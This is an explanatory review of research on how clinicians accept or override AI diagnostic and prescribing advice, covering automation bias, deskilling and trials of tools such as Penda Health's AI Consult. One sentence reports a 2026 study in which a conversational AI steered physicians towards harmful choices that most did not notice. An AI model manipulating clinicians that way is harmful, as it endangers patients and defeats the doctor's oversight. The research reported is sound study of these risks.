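A follow-up trial suggests that showing physicians how accurate the AI's advice is likely to be can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each answer, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial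 can't show which part of the display helped. Other models may be better at spotting errors planted by researchers than errors that language models tend to share.

### Do physicians learn from patients' outcomes?

Physicians might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

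The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it didn't work for anyone. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Drug works | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
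| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, following the AI's labels made them look accurate. Physicians treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so on average about 19 of the 30 patients with that label would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A physician who noticed only the recoveries would think the AI was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug.

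That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the label or treatment. Physicians still gave the drug more often to the "high sensitivity" patients and rated it more effective for them. They also believed the useless drug worked, probably because most of the patients they treated got better.

Real physicians know more about their patients and the disease than these participants could. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may be reasonable to defer to a classification system when you know nothing about the disease, and they didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI. No group saw the same labels from a human expert, so the criticism of the Qazi trial applies here too. Still, real patients' outcomes usually take longer to appear and are harder to interpret than the ones in this experiment, so doctors can't rely on outcomes alone to expose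 a bad model.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), most of the 225 physicians did not notice that an AI was steering them towards harmful choices.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that physicians copy AI advice wholesale. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's report. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and they showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the comparison doesn't show whether physicians would catch a serious error in a report.

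### When clinicians reject correct advice

The same physicians can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were wrong at first accepted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. Both error rates were therefore just over a third. Because the model was more often right in these disagreements, physicians rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

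*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites similar findings by Cabitza and colleagues. In controlled studies of AI as a second opinion, people failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and failing to use good advice did more damage. Rejecting wrong advice doesn't necessarily show good judgment. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, low agreement with wrong advice may have partly reflected a general reluctance to change answers.

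Expertise may increase this reluctance. According to epocrates, 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, and this aversion was strongest among people with high expertise. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labelled as AI advice, while less specialised physicians did not.

### Would the AI do better alone?

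Emanuel and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that when an AI is better than physicians, human review will probably make its results worse. They apply this claim to five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

The arithmetic is on their side if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose clinicians manage to correct half of the AI's errors in 1,000 decisions:

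| AI is right | Errors clinicians correct | Right answers they can spoil before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 of 200 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

When an AI is 99% accurate, a clinician who wrongly rejects even one correct answer in 100 does more harm than good by this measure. But the Seoul drug warnings were mostly wrong, so doctors greatly improved the result by overriding them.

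Emanuel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened results when the model was better. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists.

Much of their other evidence shows that AI can outperform physicians, but not that physician review makes AI's answers worse. For example, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. No physician reviewed the model's answers in that comparison.

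Their comparison between GPT-4 alone (92%) and physicians using GPT-4 (76%) has a similar weakness, because the physicians had access to the chatbot but didn't necessarily review its finished answer. The figures come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those without it scored 74%, so access barely helped. Physicians who asked poor questions may never have seen the answer that earned 92%. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw GPT-4's full analysis first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the model's 87%. So when physicians were given the model's answer, their review lowered the score only slightly, if at all.

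One reply to Emanuel and colleagues is that the AI lacks context. In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. A written case contains the facts needed to answer it, but a real patient may mention during the visit that they stopped taking a drug months ago. If the doctor overrides advice based on the old drug list, the override is right even though the AI used its data correctly. A reviewer who sees only the chart might count the override as a mistake. This reply is strongest where clinicians learn things that are never entered into the software, and it gets weaker as AI systems interview patients themselves.

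In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji warns that better performance on individual steps, such as ordering tests, may not improve patients' health. He wants comparisons in real care that measure safety, patients' experience and unintended harm. The same standard should apply to physician review, which many hospitals assume is safe without measuring its effect.

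Responsibility is another reason to keep a physician involved. epocrates notes that regulation and liability law assume a supervising human, and that no payment category exists for care without a clinician. These are obstacles to autonomous AI, but they don't show that supervision works. An AHRQ brief warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. Requiring a doctor to sign off when they have no realistic chance of finding an error mainly determines who gets the blame.

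Clinician review may be most valuable for catching rare but serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions and gets 99 right, but the one error would cause 20 units of harm. Clinicians have a 50% chance of catching that error, but they also wrongly overrule two correct decisions, causing 1 unit of harm each. On average, review lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.5% but reduces expected harm from 20 units to 12. Judging the review by accuracy alone would make it look harmful, because accuracy counts every mistake equally.

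The example assumes that clinicians can recognise the serious error, but they may miss it because cases that are hard for the AI can be hard for people too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, the AI gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases. In those cases, physicians without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. A hospital could therefore have clinicians review the decisions where their review helps most, such as those involving dangerous drugs or information missing from the record. It could let the AI handle other decisions alone if trials show that this is safe.

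### What makes clinicians more or less likely to override?

Specialist knowledge helps clinicians catch AI errors, but it doesn't protect them fully. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Experts' greater algorithm aversion can also lead them to disregard good advice.

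In the dermatology experiment, physicians' confidence was barely related to their accuracy when they worked without AI, so a doctor who felt sure enough to override the AI might not have been more likely to be right. Physicians' stated trust in AI may also be a poor guide to what they do. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, their attitudes to AI and ratings of its reliability didn't predict how much they treated patients.

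Signs of authority, such as citations, can strongly affect whether physicians accept AI advice. The 46 physicians who used a language model were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a citation. Citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77% when the physicians had initially been wrong.

*SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under a heavy mental load rejected algorithmic advice more often, sometimes at the patient's expense. Time pressure could lead doctors to either accept or reject the AI's advice, since a rushed doctor may take the quickest option. That means accepting the advice when the software has already filled in an order and ignoring it when it hasn't. Lack of time can't fully explain why physicians follow the AI's errors, since those in the Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

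Requiring a reason for every refusal makes refusing more work than accepting, and Roshanov and colleagues warned that some clinicians may accept bad advice to avoid typing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more even-handed rule, which Sokol proposed in a September 2026 opinion article. Clinicians should be able to justify both accepting and rejecting advice on grounds other than that the AI produced it, and should record their reasons. This removes the incentive to accept, but writing a reason every time would take too long, so a hospital could limit the rule to high-risk decisions.

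Fear of blame can push doctors towards following AI advice or towards overruling it. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting correct advice. Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Doctors who expect a court to ask why they ignored the computer may overrule it less often, even when they have good reason to disagree with it.

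### Does the skill needed to overrule AI last?

A clinician who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After its introduction, doctors worked with or without it depending on the date, so the researchers could see how they performed without it.

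One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

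This wasn't a randomised comparison, and other changes may have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed.

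Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the extra misses may have been mostly smaller growths. These can still matter, but the study doesn't show that doctors missed more cancers.

A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

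| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But for experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a loss might be easiest to see.

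The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark might search less actively on a day without AI, then return to searching actively after they stop using AI altogether.

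To catch polyps that the AI misses, a doctor must be able to detect them without help. Rejecting the AI's false marks is a different skill, which neither study measured. A hospital could track both skills by occasionally testing doctors on recorded examinations with known findings, including some where the AI had missed a polyp or made a false mark. Turning the AI off for real patients would be a more realistic test, but doctors could then miss more adenomas. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

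## What happens when AI advice is built into everyday care?

In most experiments with language models, researchers show clinicians the AI's advice. In a working clinic, either the software checks each case automatically or a busy clinician has to ask for help. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tried both approaches.

Most of Penda's patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda's EHR began giving reminders in 2019, based on fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time.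 But the rules couldn't cover the range of problems an officer sees in a day.

In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult, a tool that used a language model. Officers clicked a button during a visit and chose what to get feedback on, such as the notes or the treatment plan. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the replies, gave 85 of them at least 4 out of 5, and found none harmful. But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often didn't act on correct feedback. In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks.

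### One visit, from first note to prescription

Suppose an officer sees a two-year-old with a cough. When the officer types the main complaint and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average, and the officer can keep working in the meantime. The software checks again when the officer leaves the fields for clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.

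| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell to click | Nothing |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

If the officer forgets to record the child's vital signs, a red pop-up appears. If the officer later diagnoses a cold, gets a green tick, and prescribes an antibiotic, another red pop-up explains that the child probably doesn't need it. The officer can remove the antibiotic, which triggers a new check, or acknowledge the warning and keep the prescription. This makes a red warning a soft stop. A yellow warning is a passive display, which requires no response.

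Penda changed many details of the tool after trying it. In an early version, the check ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Before Penda added the green tick, officers waited in case a warning was still coming. In one faulty version, acknowledging a red pop-up triggered another check, which could produce another red pop-up.

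### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half, but they couldn't see its output. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

These are the results from March 1, after a month for officers to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate because they are worked out from the published reductions:

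| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

Even when officers had AI Consult, the physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The physicians were judging notes, so they couldn't credit an officer who asked about an allergy but didn't write it down. The tool prompted officers to write longer notes, typically 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better records of the same care. The physicians also found fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which longer notes are less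 likely to explain.

The physicians agreed only moderately on what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, perhaps partly because it tends to rate advice from a related model favorably. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Visits in the AI group took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Patients didn't clearly benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because they had got the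 medicines they wanted.

### How often officers left a warning red

The display made little difference at first. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the warnings. Penda found that the software responded too slowly when many officers used it at once, and rewrote the code. Some officers were also writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

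Managers then sent each officer their own rate of unresolved warnings alongside their colleagues' rates, and enthusiastic colleagues coached them weekly. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3% in the first month (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%), compared with 12.7% in the main period that followed.

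The delay may have mattered for one infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died in the first month. The software had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen, but red warnings weren't reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. In the group where the advice was hidden, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had recommended closer checks of the heart and lungs.

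Penda's measure counts every unresolved warning as a failure, as if officers were never right to override one. The physicians' ratings show how far the final colour could be trusted:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with a test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

More than half of the diagnoses left in red had no serious error, according to the physicians. One officer complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. An officer who wants a better ranking may abandon a sound decision like that one. A third of the treatments left with a green tick had an error. For tests, the colour was unrelated to whether officers had made a mistake.

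Officers also began to avoid red warnings. The share of visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. The officers may have become better clinicians or learned to type what the software checks for.

### A trial that followed patients

Four days after that study ended, another trial of AI Consult began at Penda's clinics, this time to test whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

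The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. The trial's results can be sorted by whether they concern the record, the decision or the patient:

| | Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
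| Record | Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Decision | Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Decision | New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Patient | Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Patient | Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The records clearly improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses, plans and completeness of the notes more highly. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, and a copied plan helps the patient only if the officer carries it out. When the researchers counted specific decisions, they found no clear improvement except in spending on antibiotics, which was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult. Running the model cost about $0.04.

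Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult before adjustment and less common after it. This can happen because the two groups of officers were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the unadjusted comparison is biased against the tool. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

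The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. If they kept any good habits from using it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) in July describes a patient who probably did benefit. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this are too rare to change the average in a trial where 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure.

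### Did officers refuse the right warnings?

The trial also assessed officers' judgment. The panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings and considered 918 of them appropriate or mostly appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Leaving out the neutral ones, officers responded like this:

| Officer's response | Appropriate warnings | Inappropriate warnings |
|---|---|---|
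| Followed fully | 180 (20%) | 9 (21%) |
| Followed partly | 532 (58%) | 16 (38%) |
| Not followed | 206 (22%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected inappropriate warnings about twice as often as appropriate ones, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. But they fully followed both kinds at the same rate. These rates are rough estimates because only 42 warnings were inappropriate.

The warnings were mostly good, so officers were usually wrong not to follow them. The panel thought they were justified in only 18 of the 232 cases where they didn't. It may have been too strict with some officers, who could have known things that weren't in the notes, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test. In Seoul, where nearly all the drug warnings were inappropriate, doctors were usually right to override them.

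Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, told the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that the trial shows AI can be integrated "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy". Officers were free to refuse the AI's advice, and Agweyu and colleagues offered them no incentives to follow it. But officers wrongly ignored some warnings, which may be one reason that better advice didn't clearly lead to better health.

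### An AI that doctors opened less and less

Doctors in an emergency department had more choice about whether to use Shaked, a system built on several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the software.

It appears to be the same Shaked that Rambam, an Israeli hospital, uses in its emergency departments. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) explains that the software works inside the hospital's systems. It reads the patient's history, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and helps doctors decide who needs a scan first. Doctors can also ask it questions about the patient, but some of its output is automatic, including alerts about patients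 who may suddenly get worse.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm. Yet doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with every additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

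Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Doctors may have used the tool less later in a shift because they were finishing cases they had already worked out. The fall over the four weeks could also mean that the novelty had worn off or that doctors had learned when the tool was useful. They were much more likely to use it when consulting radiology (odds ratio 2.98), which looks more like selective use than fatigue. To find out whether the decline did any harm, researchers would need to check what the software would have advised for the patients whose doctors didn't open it.

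Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in each unit. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. In July 2026, its developers claimed much larger savings of an hour in the time to admit patients and 25 minutes in waits for specialists (Technion UK, 2026). Low use could have hidden a real benefit, because a tool that saves 20 minutes when a doctor opens it saves an average of only six if doctors open it for 30% of patients. But the units may also have differed in other ways, and Yesil's summary doesn't mention random allocation.

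### Faster answers, but no more correct ones

Prof. Valmed is a language model system certified for medical use in the European Union. Its randomised trial, ALLIANCE, used written cases, so it shows how the system affects doctors' diagnoses of those cases, but not how they use it on a ward. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rare rheumatic disease. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the comparison group could use any resource except language models.

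| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The physicians also gave a diagnosis before using any help, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these first answers was 22.2% in the Prof. Valmed group and 23.3% in the other. Both groups therefore gained about 11 percentage points from looking something up, but physicians with the AI took less than half the time.

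It would have been hard for this AI to raise accuracy further, because its first answer was right 33.3% of the time when it worked alone, the same rate as the physicians who used it. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance. Average confidence in the Prof. Valmed group rose from 39% to 57%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 points to 24. Only 36% of the physicians said it was easy to fix mistakes when using the system.

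With just three cases, a different set could have given a different result. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues), a separate trial by some of the same researchers, reports a benefit for students.

### Automatic or on demand?

| | AI Consult, 2024 version | AI Consult, 2025 version | Shaked | Prof. Valmed |
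|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings up the advice | The officer clicks a button | The officer leaves a field | Mostly, the doctor opens it | The physician asks |
| Who gets help | Officers in about 60% of visits | Every officer who writes notes during the visit | Doctors who open it, from 68% down to 30% | Everyone in the trial's AI group |
| Who is interrupted | Nobody | Officers with a red warning | Possibly doctors whose patients may get worse | Nobody |
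| Does the clinician think first? | Not necessarily | Yes, at each step | Not necessarily | Yes, because the trial required it |

On-demand advice depends on clinicians knowing when they need it. Suppose clinicians make 100 serious mistakes in 1,000 visits, and an AI could flag 80 of them. If the AI checks every visit and clinicians act on half of its correct warnings, they fix 40 mistakes. Now suppose clinicians have to open the AI themselves. They do so in 30% of visits, but act on three-quarters of the correct warnings because they asked for the advice. If they choose visits at random, the AI flags 24 mistakes and they fix 18. If they choose well enough that those visits include 60 of the 100 mistakes, the AI flags 48 and they fix 36, with far fewer interruptions.

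Automatic checking therefore has the biggest advantage over advice that clinicians must request when they don't notice their own mistakes. Njeri might never have asked for help with a child she was about to send home. An expert who can tell which cases are difficult loses less by having to ask.

The automatic version of AI Consult also lets officers think first, since they write each entry before seeing any comment on it. But the second opinion isn't independent, because the model reads the officer's diagnosis along with the notes. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was much more likely to miss the correct diagnosis after seeing a clinician's flawed reasoning. This effect might explain why some errors received green ticks, though neither Kenyan study tested it.

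None of these studies can show that automatic advice works better than on-demand advice, because the tools used different models and the clinicians differed in training and in the patients they saw. The decline in use in Shaked's study might have happened with any new software in a crowded emergency department, and Prof. Valmed's accuracy reflects the model and the three rare diseases more than how physicians asked for its advice.

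Penda's switch from a button to automatic checks is the closest comparison, but Penda also changed the model's instructions and later added faster software, coaching and rankings. In the first weeks, officers had the automatic warnings but little of that support, and they left about as many warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them.

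## How can an interface be tested before it affects patients?

Penda discovered in working clinics that its first automatic checks came after officers had already explained the plan to the patient. A hospital can find many such faults earlier by testing in stages:

| Stage | What the hospital does | What this can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches clinicians work before building anything | Advice that would reach the wrong person or come too late | How clinicians will respond to the display |
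| Prototype test | Asks a few clinicians to try the display | Links they overlook and buttons that confuse them | Rare problems and small effects on accuracy |
| Simulation | Gives clinicians invented cases, some with planted AI errors | Whether they catch those errors | How often errors occur in real care, or how clinicians respond after months of use |
| Silent run | Runs the AI on live data with its output hidden | The number of alerts, their PPV and the patients they miss | Clinicians' responses |
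| Randomised rollout | Gives small random groups of staff different displays | Differences in real decisions | Rare harms and slow changes, such as loss of skill |

The order can vary. A silent run that starts early can supply real AI errors for the simulation.

### Watching the work and trying a prototype

In the NYU test of heart-failure advice, Blecker and colleagues planned to include senior physicians. The first one they interviewed relied entirely on junior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to write orders, so the researchers recruited no other senior physicians. An alert that appears when someone places an order would never reach that physician, however well designed.

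The researchers built both versions of the advice in a test copy of the EHR. They told participants that the patient was in hospital for something other than heart failure, such as pneumonia, and asked them to order the next morning's blood tests. Seven of the 12 participants overlooked the passive link, a finding that is more convincing because nobody had told them to look for heart-failure advice. Four of those seven had already seen the same advice as a pop-up.

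Participants also found the "order" and "do not order" buttons confusing. Some who were covering for colleagues wanted to dismiss the advice for themselves but leave it for the patient's regular team. The hospital learned all this from sessions that took only 11 to 29 minutes each. But the test couldn't show how clinicians would react to the pop-up on a busy ward, where they later responded to only 1.7% of the interruptive alerts.

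Staff can also inspect a display against a checklist, without recruiting users. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* (2021), Zheng, Van Dort and colleagues asked 18 staff at six Australian hospitals to assess their drug alerts with 66 yes-or-no questions. Agreement between colleagues assessing the same system ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One participant couldn't answer some questions because they had never seen the doctors' screen. The researchers recommend that clinical and technical staff fill in the checklist together. Designers can use the checklist to look for common faults, but one person's score is too unreliable to show that a display is safe.

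### How many users are enough?

If a problem affects a share q of users, the chance that a test with n users reveals it is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a problem affects each user with probability q, the chance that all n users avoid it is (1 − q)^n. The popular advice to test with five users comes from 1990s work by the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, in which the average problem affected 31% of users.

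| Share of users affected (q) | Chance that 5 users reveal it | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (the overlooked NYU link) | 99% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 0.31 | 84% | Almost 100% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 54% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 14% | 230 |

Five users are enough to find most common problems, and a team can fix those and test again with five more. This estimate assumes that the test users resemble the real ones and that the observer recognises the problems. If a display confuses only night nurses, a test with 45 daytime doctors won't reveal the problem.

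The formula also assumes that the situation causing the problem comes up in the test. Suppose that in one case in 200, two drug warnings appear together and one hides the dose shown in the other. Half of clinicians then prescribe the wrong dose. If 12 clinicians each work through 10 ordinary cases, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 26%. If the researchers give every clinician one case with both warnings, the chance is more than 99.9%. A test therefore needs scenarios designed to expose rare, dangerous problems, because adding ordinary cases is a very slow way to find them.

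Usability rules for medical devices take a similar approach. The international standard IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to identify the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and to test whether the design controls the risk. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors focuses the final test on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users under realistic conditions. By the formula, a test with 15 people has only a 54% chance of revealing a mistake that 5% of users would make, so passing it doesn't rule out serious mistakes.

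### Simulated clinicians

*SimClinician* (2025) is a platform for testing an interface before recruiting any clinicians. Its dashboard helps psychologists assess depression and post-traumatic stress disorder by showing an AI's estimate of severity along with evidence from the patient's voice, words and face. In the experiment, a program took the psychologist's place and accepted the estimate, raised it, lowered it or deferred the decision at random, with probabilities the researchers had set.

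The researchers simulated 480,000 decisions from 276 recorded interviews, with 10,000 decisions for each of 48 combinations of display, time limit and decision style. The program accepted the AI's estimate 22.9 percentage points more often when overriding it required an extra confirmation step.

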